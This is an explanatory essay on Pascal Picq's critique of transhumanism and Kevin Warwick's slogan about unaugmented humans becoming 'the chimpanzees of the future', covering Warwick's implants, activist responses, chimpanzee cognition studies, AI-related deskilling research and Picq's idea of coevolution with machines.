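# Pascal Picq's critique of transhumanism and the slogan "the chimpanzees of the future"

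## Where does the phrase "the chimpanzees of the future" come from, and how did Picq take it up?

Pascal Picq is a French palaeoanthropologist who studies human origins through fossils and comparison with living apes. Since 2017 he has also written about robots, artificial intelligence and transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to raise people's physical and mental abilities beyond their present limits. He is a critic of transhumanism, but his 2019 book takes its title from the claim that those who stay merely human will be "the chimpanzees of the future". French writers attribute this line to Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines).

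The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 to mean humanity taking charge of its own evolution through science. *Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, describes the hoped-for result as a being with faculties superior to ours, able for instance to see in the dark and free of fatigue. The means is augmentation, which uses implants, drugs, genetic changes or other technology to raise a healthy person's capacities rather than repair an injury or illness. A chip that gave an extra sense to someone with normal senses would be augmentation, while a pacemaker is a repair. However, *Re-Designing Humankind* (Cerqui and Warwick, 2008) observes that what counts as enhancement today may well count as therapy tomorrow.

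Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who first defined "cyborg" in 1960, included people altered by drugs, and the philosopher Andy Clark counts anyone who uses technological devices, implanted or not. Warwick uses the word more narrowly, and his sense is the one relevant to the slogan. According to the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who began fieldwork on his experiments in 2004, he defines a cyborg as the fusion of a human nervous system with machines.

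Picq studied physics before turning to palaeoanthropology, worked at Duke University in North Carolina and became a senior lecturer at the Collège de France in Paris. His publisher's catalogue page, Odile Jacob's *Pascal Picq*, lists eighteen titles, on subjects from the earliest human ancestors to tigers. Three of his books deal with the present subject. *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ?* (2017) is about whether great apes, politicians or robots will take power, and spends two of its three parts on monkeys and apes before turning to machines. *Le Nouvel Âge de l'humanité* (2018) explains the challenges of transhumanism to a secondary-school pupil. *L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* (2019) uses the borrowed phrase in its title, and its subtitle calls for an anthropology of intelligences, in the plural.

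### Warwick's two implants

Warwick became a professor at the University of Reading in 1988 and is famous for experiments on his own body. On 24 August 1998 a doctor made a hole in his upper left arm, inserted a capsule 22 millimetres long and 4 millimetres wide, and closed the cut with two stitches. Warwick's retrospective paper *Transhumanism* (2016) explains that the capsule held a radio-frequency identification device. Such a device has no battery, but its antenna draws power from a nearby coil to transmit a number. Antennas around the department picked up the signal, and a computer then opened his laboratory door, switched on the lights and greeted him with "Hello". Warwick recalled in *Cyborg 1.0*, a 2000 essay for the magazine Wired, that the chip stayed in for nine days. It had no contact with his nerves, so it did not make him a cyborg by his own strict definition.

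Warwick's 2002 electrodes did reach his nerves. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) dates the two-hour operation to 14 March. Doctors implanted a square of 100 tiny electrodes, four millimetres on a side, in the median nerve of his left forearm. A computer could read the nerve's activity and stimulate it. While at Columbia University in New York, Warwick closed a robotic hand in Reading and received pulses that conveyed the force at its fingertips. He also drove a wheelchair, took in signals from an ultrasonic sensor and changed the colour of a piece of jewellery. His wife Irena had an implant too, and he told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that if she moved her hand three times, his nervous system received three pulses.

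These results were real but small. Sending one pulse per movement is telegraphy, which is roughly Warwick's own word for it, and nothing in the experiments improved his memory or reasoning. Cerqui told the magazine that she had met people who were fascinated by the work and engineers who did not think it was real science.

Warwick made his forecasts about the fate of ordinary humans before the implants, so they do not depend on them. In Times Higher Education in 1997, he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence in the not too distant future and that people must then be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. He described no escape then, but the implants later offered one, and the publisher's description of his book *I, Cyborg* presents it as an inquiry into whether people can "avoid obsolescence" by improving themselves with technology. So the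 reasoning behind the slogan is that machines far more intelligent than people will come to make the important decisions, that an unaided brain will not be able to keep up with them or even communicate with them properly, and that people can continue to matter only by merging with them.

### The missing original

The line owes its French career largely to Pièces et main d'œuvre (PMO, "parts and labour"), a Grenoble group of anonymous writers opposed to technocracy and transhumanism. PMO's source is the Paris newspaper Libération of 12 May 2002. The date is plausible. Warwick was two months out of surgery and much in demand, and later that month, as the University of Sussex (2002) announced, he was to speak there under the title "When will Cyborgs rule the World?". But several searches have failed to turn up the Libération article, and they have produced no English original of the sentence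 either. (12 May 2002 was a Sunday, which points to the paper's weekend edition.)

This matters more because PMO does not always quote the same words. In Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Entretien avec Le Comptoir*, a 2018 interview, people who decide to remain human and refuse to augment themselves ("s'augmenter") will have a serious handicap and be the future sub-species. In the group's *M. Picq fait de la prospective*, a hostile review of Picq's 2017 book, they refuse to have implants ("s'implanter"). Both texts cite the same issue of Libération. The cover of the group's 2017 manifesto uses a third verb, "s'améliorer" (to improve oneself). The newspaper can have printed at most one of these verbs, and if Warwick spoke English to the reporter, even that one is a translation.

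The verbs differ in meaning. Almost everyone tries to improve, and a drug can augment a person, but an implant requires surgery. "S'implanter" best fits what Warwick was doing and saying in the spring of 2002, which is a reason to prefer it, but not proof.

He probably used the phrase, or something very close to it. In 2008 he told Scientific American that people who refuse implants would be "some sort of subspecies", and he went on to compare them with cows. That is the closest English remark on record, and it makes the same point as the French line without mentioning chimpanzees.

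A 2008 chapter by Cerqui and Warwick compares future humans to chimpanzees. They attribute to Warwick the view that future humans will be a sub-species, useless in a society led by machines, and say that he began to turn himself into a cyborg to avoid that fate. In a later passage, which draws on Warwick's earlier book *March of the Machines*, they invite readers to imagine belonging to a new breed of cyborgs or intelligent machines. Their best available guess is that this breed would treat the remaining humans as humans treat chimpanzees and other animals. They point out that people do not elect apes to government, but shoot them, cage them, take away their habitat and stare at them in zoos.

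In the chapter, Warwick takes the comparison from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in which man is to the superman what the ape is to man, "a laughing stock or painful embarrassment". He cites Nietzsche again in the 2016 paper, but there he only asks whether transhumans will regard humans much as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees, and he leaves the question open.

These texts differ from the slogan in two ways. First, the slogan gives the unaugmented a handicap, like that of a slow runner, whereas the chapter has them dominated, partly because the new breed has reason to fear them. The humans in the imagined scene are already trying to destroy it, so leaving them any power would be dangerous. Second, the chapter uses "sub-species" to mean a rank, a position in which the stronger party keeps the weaker. The term can hardly be zoological, since nobody inherits an implant and Warwick's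 chip was removed after nine days. The chapter also counts apes among our "evolutionary ancestors", but any palaeoanthropologist would object that living apes are our cousins.

Cerqui, Warwick's co-author, also disagreed with him. She shares his belief that *Homo sapiens* may well disappear, but the chapter records her view that humans should preserve themselves as a species and study other options. She denies that the process is natural evolution, arguing that people choose what to build and then cite evolution to justify their choices. This objection is more fundamental than a dispute over dates or technical feasibility. If she is right, the future the slogan describes, in which the augmented treat everyone else like zoo animals, is not inevitable, because someone would have to decide to build it.

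### From badge to book title

Pièces et main d'œuvre (PMO) read the line as a threat and adopted the name for itself. Its *A Call from the Chimpanzees of the Future*, dated 5 November 2014, already speaks in the name of "we, chimpanzees of the future" and ends with an appeal to save words and destroy machines. The group explained its choice in an interview with Christophe Noisette of the French newsletter Inf'OGM. In *Le transhumanisme ou la fin de l'espèce humaine ?*, Noisette (2017) reports the group's argument that no law will force anyone to become a man-machine, but those who abstain will find themselves in a lower species, and everyone knows what happens to lower species. The slogan concerns people who decide to stay human, but in the 2018 interview PMO added those who could not augment themselves even if they wanted to.

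The full-length version, *Manifeste des chimpanzés du futur*, appeared in September 2017. *Histoire d'un livre*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre (PMO), says that the Paris publisher Seuil encouraged the book for eight months, then demanded cuts when the text was ready for the printer. Among other things, the editor wanted no insults that likened people to animals, which PMO found an odd request because the group called themselves chimpanzees. The group broke with Seuil and published the 348-page book itself. The cover text calls on readers to resist a "neo-Nazism" that has come out of the laboratories, and the group urged supporters to form bands of Chimpanzees of the Future everywhere. By November, PMO's leaflet *Contre le transhumanisme et sa propagande, à Bordeaux comme ailleurs*, written against a conference in Bordeaux, was using the phrase and crediting it to Warwick.

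PMO's badge gives "chimpanzee" a positive meaning but keeps the rest of Warwick's claim. PMO agrees with him that there will be two camps, that technology will divide them and that the augmented intend to rule. It sides with the chimpanzees, the "humans of animal origin", against the "inhumans" with a mechanical future, but Picq rejects the choice between the two camps.

Picq came to the phrase late. PMO complained in its review of his 2017 book that he discussed apes and robots but never mentioned Warwick's threat. Two years later, Picq used the phrase in a title. It is unclear where he found it. The obvious guess is PMO, which had made it a rallying cry in France and used it against him in a review, but this is only a guess.

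In *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?*, an interview for the French software company Dassault Systèmes' 2018 corporate report, Picq attributes the phrase to "one of the pioneers of robotics". He gives no name, but he almost certainly means Warwick. As Picq retells it, the pioneer claimed that those who refuse to accept AI will be the chimpanzees of the future. Picq adds that the man does not seem to understand how intelligent chimpanzees are.

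Warwick's warning was about people without implants, and in the spring of 2002 that meant practically the whole human race, since hardly anyone had electrodes in a nerve. The version about AI applies only to people who avoid a kind of software, and they can escape the chimpanzees' fate by using a program, without surgery or any other change to the body. Someone who uses AI is already a cyborg in Clark's wide sense of the word, but not in Warwick's. By Warwick's reasoning, even a person who chats with an AI all day would still end up in the same position as cows, because the person's brain would still be unaided and the machines would still be far ahead.

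Picq's wording is a different claim from Warwick's, and one can accept either without the other. A person may welcome AI but not want augmentation. Picq's position is close to this, since he wants people to evolve alongside intelligent machines and fears only that they will let the machines do their physical and mental work for them. He is therefore one of the chimpanzees under Warwick's wording but not under his own.

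The 2019 title also pairs artificial intelligence with the chimpanzees, and it doesn't mention implants. Picq's answer in the company's report is limited evidence on its own, because the conversation had opened with a question about the acceptance of artificial intelligence and he may just have fitted the line to that topic.

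## Why does Picq reject the choice between augmentation and obsolescence?

Picq makes his objection across interviews and several books. He argues that people who use "chimpanzee" as a byword for inferiority know little about chimpanzees. He also objects to the transhumanists' reason for wanting augmentation, which he takes to be a belief that humans stopped improving in the late twentieth century. Finally, he holds that machines threaten people mainly by making them idle. Researchers have produced evidence relevant to all three points, but Picq does not cite their studies in his interviews, and several appeared after his 2019 book.

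### How clever are chimpanzees?

Picq gave no examples when he said that whoever coined the slogan underrates chimpanzees. The most famous evidence for his view comes from Kyoto University, where researchers taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen, with the numerals in new positions on every trial. When the young were about five years old, the researchers made the task harder. As soon as the animal touched the first numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. With five numerals, a chimpanzee that guessed would succeed once in 120 attempts.

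In that version the animal can study the screen for as long as it likes before the first touch. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), limited the viewing time. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then the squares covered them automatically. The shortest exposure is about the interval between two human eye movements, so nobody can scan the screen in that time. The researchers compared nine university students with two chimpanzees, Ai and her young son Ayumu. At the longest exposure, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, the students and Ayumu both got about 80 per cent of trials right. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed near 80.

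The paper concludes that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, but only one young chimpanzee, Ayumu, took the timed test against humans. His mother scored below the students' average and, like them, got worse as the numerals were shown for less time. The chimpanzees also had much more practice. Each did ten sessions of fifty trials, after years of work with numerals, while each student did one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. In a later test, two trained students clearly beat him.

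The primatologist Frans de Waal was not impressed that people had caught up with Ayumu on five numerals. In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, he points out that Ayumu can remember nine with 80 per cent accuracy, but he leaves out an important detail, how long the nine stayed visible. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, credit the 2007 experiment with nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, but its timed test used five. Errors on such tasks also don't measure memory alone. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study with two-digit numerals, found that chimpanzees did worse with longer sequences even when the numerals stayed uncovered.

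The claim that chimpanzees outdo us at this kind of memory is therefore weak. But Picq's argument requires only that chimpanzees be intelligent, and an ape that does at a glance what most people must train to do is enough to show that. Matsuzawa himself, in a remark that de Waal reprints, called this memory "one thing" that chimpanzees do better.

Reasoning is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence than rapid recall is, and the evidence on chimpanzees' reasoning is newer and in some ways better. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. ThePrint's *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ* reports that each of the five experiments involved between 15 and 23 animals. A researcher hid food in one of several boxes and gave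 the chimpanzee clues. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing a rattle was a weak one.

In the first two experiments, each chimpanzee chose a box after one clue, received a clue about the other box and could then choose again. The animals mostly kept their choice if the first clue was stronger and switched if it was weaker. An animal simply drawn to the sight of food might do the same, so the later experiments, which ScienceAlert describes, matter more. When the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, most chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over one with no clue, so they had kept the weaker evidence in mind. They gave more weight to the sound of a second piece of food dropping into a box than to a repeat of the same rattle. Finally, when the researchers discredited a clue by revealing that the "apple" was a picture or that the rattle came from a stone, the chimpanzees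 changed their minds more often.

That last result is the hardest to explain as simple attraction, because the chimpanzees were responding to the fact that their reason for choosing a box no longer held. The experiments only tested choices about food in boxes, and Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that "vast differences" remain between chimpanzees and humans. But Picq is right to object to using "chimpanzee" to mean "stupid".

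I doubt that this weakens Warwick's comparison much, because he was comparing power, and apes' intelligence has not saved them from hunters or zoos. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, Picq's 2017 book opens with the forecast that the great apes will have disappeared by 2050, and later says that the last survivors will live in remnants of forest or, more probably, in zoos. He extends the forecast to monkeys, which cannot be right as it stands, since macaques thrive in many Asian cities. The group turned the passage against him, remarking that he knows what awaits the chimpanzees of the future. Signs of chimpanzee intelligence make Warwick's comparison more worrying for us, because if an animal that can weigh evidence still ends up in a zoo, an unaugmented human's reason is no protection either.

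A stronger reply would dispute the assumption that greater intelligence leads to domination. The science columnist F. D. Flam does this in ThePrint, suggesting that people expect a cleverer machine to rule them because humans are hierarchical primates who associate high rank with dominance. She also concedes that humans have nearly driven chimpanzees to extinction. But that happened partly because people wanted land and meat, as well as because they were clever, so the fate of unaugmented humans would depend on what augmented humans wanted. Cerqui makes a similar objection, that somebody has to choose the future Warwick describes.

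Picq also makes an argument from chimpanzees that doesn't depend on dominance. In the 2017 book he asks how people who cannot understand the minds of their nearest relatives will cope with artificial ones. He told Dassault Systèmes that researchers once studied animals as "black boxes", recording behaviour without asking what went on in the brain, and that people now approach AI in the same way. He added that the Japanese are ahead in the study of animal behaviour and also accept humanoid robots more readily, but he gives no evidence that one leads to the other. Skill in understanding chimpanzees may also not carry over to AI, because chimpanzees share our ancestry and the plan of our brains, and AI systems do not.

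### Did human beings peak in the late twentieth century?

Picq told Dassault Systèmes that transhumanists contend humans reached their peak in the late twentieth century in life expectancy, health, cognitive ability and physiology, and that they call for technological augmentation in response. He commented, "I don't believe that is what will happen." The word "that" more naturally refers to the augmentation than to the peak, which he never calls a myth, and he goes straight on to the third coevolution he expects instead.

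Elsewhere Picq accepts something very similar to it. In a signed statement on *Who will take power?* (2017), Odile Jacob's English page for his book on apes, politicians and robots, he says new technologies allow us to improve bodies and minds that have reached "the outer reaches of their 'natural' evolution". The statement may belong to another work, because the page's summary, about seven great periods of progress, doesn't match reviewers' descriptions of that book. The inverted commas around "natural" matter because Picq says in the same passage that stone tools and fire changed the bodies and brains of early humans some two million years ago, so in his view technology has influenced human evolution almost from the start.

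Picq does not dismiss the transhumanists' promises as empty. 2 Seas Agency's *The New Age For Humanity*, a synopsis of his 2018 book for foreign publishers, presents transhumanism as much more than a passing fad. In a passage that À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* quotes with contempt, his 2019 book looks forward to a decade of possibilities "while awaiting the promises of transhumanism". It adds that technologies will not be enough unless humanity adopts an evolutionary outlook that brings human, animal and artificial intelligence together. Picq therefore denies that the transhumanists' remedy is sufficient, but largely leaves their diagnosis unchallenged.

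The diagnosis is only partly right. In *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?*, Marck, Antero and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 120 years of records on height, lifespan and physical performance. All three rose steeply during the twentieth century but have slowed or stopped rising in recent decades. The record for the longest documented human life fits the pattern, since nobody is known to have matched Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

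Life expectancy, the first item on Picq's list, did not peak then. For French women, it rose from about 83 years at birth in 2000 to about 85 and a half in 2024. But the pace has changed. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by roughly five and a half months with each successive birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast about half that gain and expect no birth year to average 100. Much of the earlier progress came from saving small children, and in rich countries few of those deaths are left to prevent. These forecasts fall far short of the magazine headline recalled by CNRS Le journal, which announced that people would one day be able to live for 300 years.

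Cognitive performance has peaked in some places, but the peak doesn't look like a biological limit. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that Norwegian military conscripts' test scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so the cause must be something in the men's surroundings rather than a change in which families were having children. This fits Picq's description of humans, in the same interview, as "a very malleable species", able to change quickly in body and mind. If conditions can lower the scores, they can presumably raise them again without implants.

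Maximum lifespan is a harder case for Picq. If about 120 years is close to the limit for an unaltered body, a transhumanist can reply that only technology will get us past it, and Picq's remark about the peak is no argument against this. Doubting that a longer life is worth the trouble is a separate objection.

The dispute also doesn't address Warwick's fear that machines would overtake people, which could happen even if people were still improving by every measure. Picq's point therefore applies to transhumanists who promise health and long life, but hardly to Warwick, whose phrase he borrowed.

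### The Planet of the Apes syndrome

Picq's argument about passive reliance is closer to Warwick's, because it is about who ends up in charge. He takes it from Pierre Boulle's 1963 novel *La Planète des singes* (Planet of the Apes), in which space travellers find a world where apes rule and humans live like animals. Humans had ruled there while machines made everything they needed and tame apes waited on them, but they stopped exerting their bodies and minds, and their servants took over. Picq uses the term "Planet of the Apes syndrome" for the decline of people who let others, or machines, do their physical and mental work.

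In a passage quoted by Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Picq warns that people will "passively" give power to robots, rather than lose it in an uprising like the one in the *Terminator* films. He argues that artificial intelligence makes life so easy that people fall into physical and intellectual laziness. Warwick warned that people who refused the technology would fall behind, but Picq thinks the danger is greatest for those who rely on it.

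Pièces et main d'œuvre trace this story to Greek and Roman tales of peoples softened by luxury, and they mention Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), in which dogs inherit the earth from listless humans. They agree with the moral, saying that the will to live wastes away like an unused body. But a novel is only an illustration, and Picq needs some reason to think that real people would decline in the same way.

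Picq's political argument draws on Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century French writer who coined the phrase "voluntary servitude". La Boétie asked how one man could rule over millions, and answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him and falls as soon as they stop serving. Picq applies the phrase to people who make themselves dependent on machines.

The borrowing is looser than it looks. La Boétie's servitude has a tyrant who profits from it, and Picq's robots don't want anything. Pièces et main d'œuvre argue that the masters are still there, behind the machines: the financiers, designers and operators. Nothing in Picq's argument rules them out, but to call the problem laziness is to blame the user for a dependence that others may have designed and sold. The way out is different too. La Boétie's subjects are free once they refuse to serve, whereas people who have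 forgotten how to do something cannot get the skill back by refusing help. (In an undated lecture, Picq, in *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, extends the worry to attention, and asks what submission to networks and attention-seeking algorithms does to a brain made for exchange with others.)

Picq does not oppose delegation in itself. In pages of the 2017 book reproduced by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he considers a world in which robots do the work and humans have *otium*, the Roman word for leisure spent on worthwhile pursuits, and calls it a reasonable utopia. This fits poorly with the syndrome, since Boulle's humans also had plenty of leisure. Presumably the difference is what people do with their free time. The practical question is then whether people who stay busy but hand over part of a task keep the ability to do it.

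*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors may become worse at finding growths unaided once they have worked with AI. The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors did without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

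A six-point drop is worrying, especially among specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without the software beforehand. The patients before and after were different people, and the centres were doing more examinations in the later period, so haste or fatigue may account for part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors had lost skill or only the habit of paying close attention. If the software was the cause, the result supports Picq's fear of dependence but not his explanation of it, because the doctors were hardly lazy and were still doing the examinations themselves.

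An experiment with programmers bears more directly on Picq's distinction between active and passive use. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make people significantly faster either. Those who left the coding to it tended to score below 40 per cent, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, about the same as those who worked alone.

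Picq would predict this pattern, and random assignment makes the main result more reliable than the Polish one. The comparison within the AI group is much less reliable, because only a handful of people used each style and they chose it themselves, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what a year of such work would do.

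Even if active use does preserve skill, it doesn't address Warwick's fear that machines will surpass unaided brains. Picq's answer depends on his confidence that robots will not take power unless people give it to them. Pièces et main d'œuvre see no reason why machines so intelligent and autonomous should care whether the human species survives. La Boétie's tyrant depends on his subjects and so falls when they stop serving him, but a machine that no longer needed people would not fall that way, however alert and hard-working they had remained.

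## What does Picq propose instead, and is it a milder transhumanism?

Picq's alternative is coevolution, by which he means that several species or systems change at once, each altering the selection pressures on the others. He wants people to evolve alongside intelligent machines, without merging with them as Warwick urged or leaving everything to them. He explained the idea in the Dassault Systèmes interview, which appeared in the company's report for 2018. When the company reposted the interview on 28 June 2019, the introduction described *L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* as already published, so the interview probably reflects his thinking at about the time of that book.

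### Three coevolutions

Picq begins with a simpler relation, co-adaptation, which he illustrates with orchids and butterflies. An orchid with a slightly deeper tube forces the butterfly to push further in for its food, so the insect carries off more pollen. A butterfly with a slightly longer tongue then feeds better on the deeper flowers. Over many generations the tube and the tongue both lengthen, until neither species could survive without the other.

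Picq told Dassault Systèmes that coevolution involves more than two species. One performs a service for another, which performs one for a third, and so on, so a change in any of them affects the whole ecosystem. Biologists usually count pairs as well. They treat the orchid and its pollinator as a textbook case of coevolution, and call it "diffuse" when many species take part. Picq's argument depends on the idea of a network, whatever the label, because he wants to include other animals as well as people and machines.

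His first coevolution includes all organisms and has never stopped. Humans are still evolving with the microbes that live in and on them, and he notes that AI tools now help researchers understand these communities.

The second coevolution is between biology and culture. New techniques and customs change how people eat, work and trade, and those changes act on the body. Elsewhere Picq gives the example of how stone tools and fire affected early humans, but the effect of milk is better documented. Where people kept cattle, adults who could still digest milk sugar had an advantage, and the genes responsible spread. Picq calls this coevolution "exclusively human", which is probably too strong. Killer whales pass on different ways of hunting, and some biologists argue that these traditions have influenced the whales' genes.

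Picq believes that a third coevolution is about to begin, as digital technologies transform people's relations with ecosystems and other species. His example is One Health, an approach to emerging diseases that combines veterinary medicine, human medicine and new technology. He doesn't spell out the steps, but software might, for example, detect an outbreak of flu in poultry early enough for farmers to vaccinate the birds. Selection would then favour strains that can evade the vaccine, and fewer people would fall ill. The technology would have changed the conditions for the virus, the birds and people, but for this to be coevolution, the technology must also change in response to them.

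### Darwinian digital space

Picq calls the environment in which technology evolves "Darwinian digital space". He told Dassault Systèmes that part of AI, with its connected objects and learning algorithms, is already moving towards "artificial Darwinism". In extracts from his 2017 book included in the review by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with the first "evolutionary economics", in 1912, and likens the inventor and the entrepreneur to variation and selection in biology. New features appear without serving any plan, and those that survive selection change the environment for everything else.

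Some software evolves in nearly this sense. An evolutionary algorithm generates many versions of a solution, keeps the best and varies them again. But developers train most current AI models by repeatedly adjusting one network to reduce its errors, which is not selection among rivals. Picq also mentions self-driving cars whose algorithms imitate swarms and schools of fish, but a design borrowed from nature does not necessarily evolve. The comparison works best for markets, where firms copy successful products and drop failures. However, investors and customers do the selecting in a market, and they have purposes, and some have far more money than others.

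Picq's tone also changed. In 2017 he warned that this digital space "increasingly escapes our control and our power". In the software company's report, he described the space without mentioning a loss of control, and spoke of businesses moving into new entrepreneurial ecosystems.

His remedy is an "anthropology of intelligences", a study of human, animal and artificial minds together. The plural matters, and it disappears in the English subtitle that the publisher gives in Odile Jacob's *Results for the keyword animal intelligence*, "For an Anthropology of Intelligence". Picq thinks people are unprepared for artificial minds for the same reason that they deny apes a social and political intelligence. (In French, artificial intelligence and animal intelligence even share the initials IA.)

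In a lecture at Nantes, Picq applied the idea to human origins. He proposed that people stop looking for "illusory" extraterrestrial intelligences and recognise the many intelligences on this planet. He also wants to rethink how our ancestors became human in the light of their exchanges with one another and with other intelligences. The university's page doesn't date the lecture, but it probably came after the interview, because the page calls him a former researcher at the Collège de France and the interview's biographical note describes him as still working there. His interest has lasted. Odile Jacob's *Catalogue « Des livres à offrir »* lists an October 2024 book in which he asks whether machines will one day have an artificial mind and be able to philosophise.

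### Augmented intelligence and leisure

Picq wants machines to add to people's abilities without replacing them. In 2017 he wrote that augmented intelligence is "our only chance". For example, a doctor might read a scan and then compare their reading with a program's opinion. A doctor who signs whatever the program produces would be on the way to the Planet of the Apes syndrome.

The term "augmented intelligence" is awkwardly close to the transhumanists' "augmentation". Picq told Dassault Systèmes, approvingly, that he sees "men and women with augmented cognitive capacities" in the latest management practices. A program that helps a healthy person think does raise that person's capacities, but so does a pocket calculator, and using one doesn't make someone a transhumanist. It is more useful to distinguish tools that a person can put down from lasting changes to the body. Nearly all of Picq's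 examples are tools, though he doesn't make this distinction himself when he recommends augmented intelligence.

Picq's utopia, in which robots work and humans have leisure, starts from *The Second Machine Age*, by the American researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. He credits them with imagining a world without physical or mental drudgery, in which everyone receives a comfortable minimum income. Picq calls this utopia reasonable, although he asks whether such a society could avoid a widening split between an elite and everyone else. He mentions the films *Elysium* and *In Time*, whose elites live apart and enjoy eternal life, and connects them with the transhumanist projects of Singularity University in California.

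For the nearer future, he favours more automation. He complains that France has preferred exploiting people to trusting robots, points out that Germany has both more robots and more industrial jobs, and asks whether installing machines isn't better than moving production abroad. The German example shows that robots and jobs can coexist, but not that the robots saved the jobs, since a country with strong exports can support many of both.

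This programme is in some tension with augmented intelligence, because giving work to robots replaces people on a large scale. Picq could answer that people may give up their jobs and still keep their abilities if they use their leisure actively. But they would also need an income, which would depend on who owned the robots and what the owners were required to share.

### Is Picq for or against transhumanism?

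Picq's 2018 book and his interview seem to give opposite answers. 2 Seas Agency's synopsis of the book presents transhumanism as a new era that is already leading humanity into "a third coevolution", whereas Picq contrasts the two in the interview. The agency was selling translation rights and may have blurred the distinction, but the French edition's blurb doesn't entirely resolve the apparent contradiction.

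In his signed part of the blurb for *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité*, Picq (2018) sounds amused by the Californian "prophets" and writes of a digital fairy whose magic will free humans from their condition as two-legged caterpillars. He calls transhumanism a programme and posthumanism its goal, the use of human creativity to go beyond the human condition. The unsigned text that follows is more solemn. It describes transhumanism as the outcome of millions of years of evolution and posthumanism as a break with it, and warns that humanity may not survive the new era.

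Picq could reconcile the two positions by accepting that technology will go on changing people, as tools and fire did, and objecting only to leaving humanity behind. But in his signed statement on the Odile Jacob page, he writes that only the scope and speed of change are new and that the evolutionary mechanisms remain the same. If so, it is hard to say at what point change would leave humanity behind.

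The proposed distinction also relies on a meaning of "posthuman" that many transhumanists reject. In his January 2017 talk *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, Marc Roux of the Association française transhumaniste says that American transhumanists use the word for a greatly improved human, while many French-speaking critics take it to mean something that comes after humans and is bound to be inhuman. In the American sense, the posthuman differs from the transhuman only in degree.

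### The charge of submission

Pièces et main d'œuvre had already decided that Picq was on the transhumanists' side. In the review of 5 September 2017, the group calls him a "propagandist of submission" and classes him with Warwick, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the French commentator Laurent Alexandre. It bases its argument on two of Picq's favourite words.

The group also objects to the word "evolution". In the introduction to his 2017 book, Picq announces that a new phase of human evolution has begun. The group replies that nothing about this phase is natural, and that scientists, engineers, managers and entrepreneurs produced it, not humanity as a whole. Calling their work evolution makes their choices look like a process that nobody could have stopped. Cerqui made much the same objection to Warwick. It applies to Picq when he writes that a connected, globalised society "imposes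 itself on us", and when he attributes distrust of researchers and entrepreneurs to human societies' hatred of change, since a person might have good reasons to distrust a particular entrepreneur.

The other word is "adaptation". Picq says people should be neither anxious about the upheavals nor glad of them, but must adapt. Pièces et main d'œuvre compares this to a wreck drifting with the current. The group asks why anyone should come to terms with machines designed to make people obsolete, and also pay for the research through taxes.

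The review is a polemic, full of insults, and the reviewers chose the extracts. It appeared before the 2018 and 2019 books, so it can't show what Picq later said about the third coevolution. The grouping with Warwick also doesn't fit well, because Warwick's solution was an implant, while Picq's is to stay active and understand the machines.

Picq's best reply is in a passage that the review itself reprints. He writes that humans are "more than ever" the actors in these upheavals, though not always conscious ones, and that they feel too little responsibility towards later generations. He takes from Darwin the lessons that people live on past adaptations and that what worked before may not suit a world they have since changed. He adds that present choices limit later generations' freedom to form their own idea of progress, and complains that politicians don't discuss any of this. He would have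 no reason to complain if he believed the outcome was fixed. The passage also fits his warning that robots will have power only if people hand it to them.

Picq's biology also supports his position. Living things can adapt by changing their surroundings, as beavers do when they dam rivers. If people and machines coevolve, people shape machines as much as machines shape them, and "adapting" could include refusing a technology or redesigning it.

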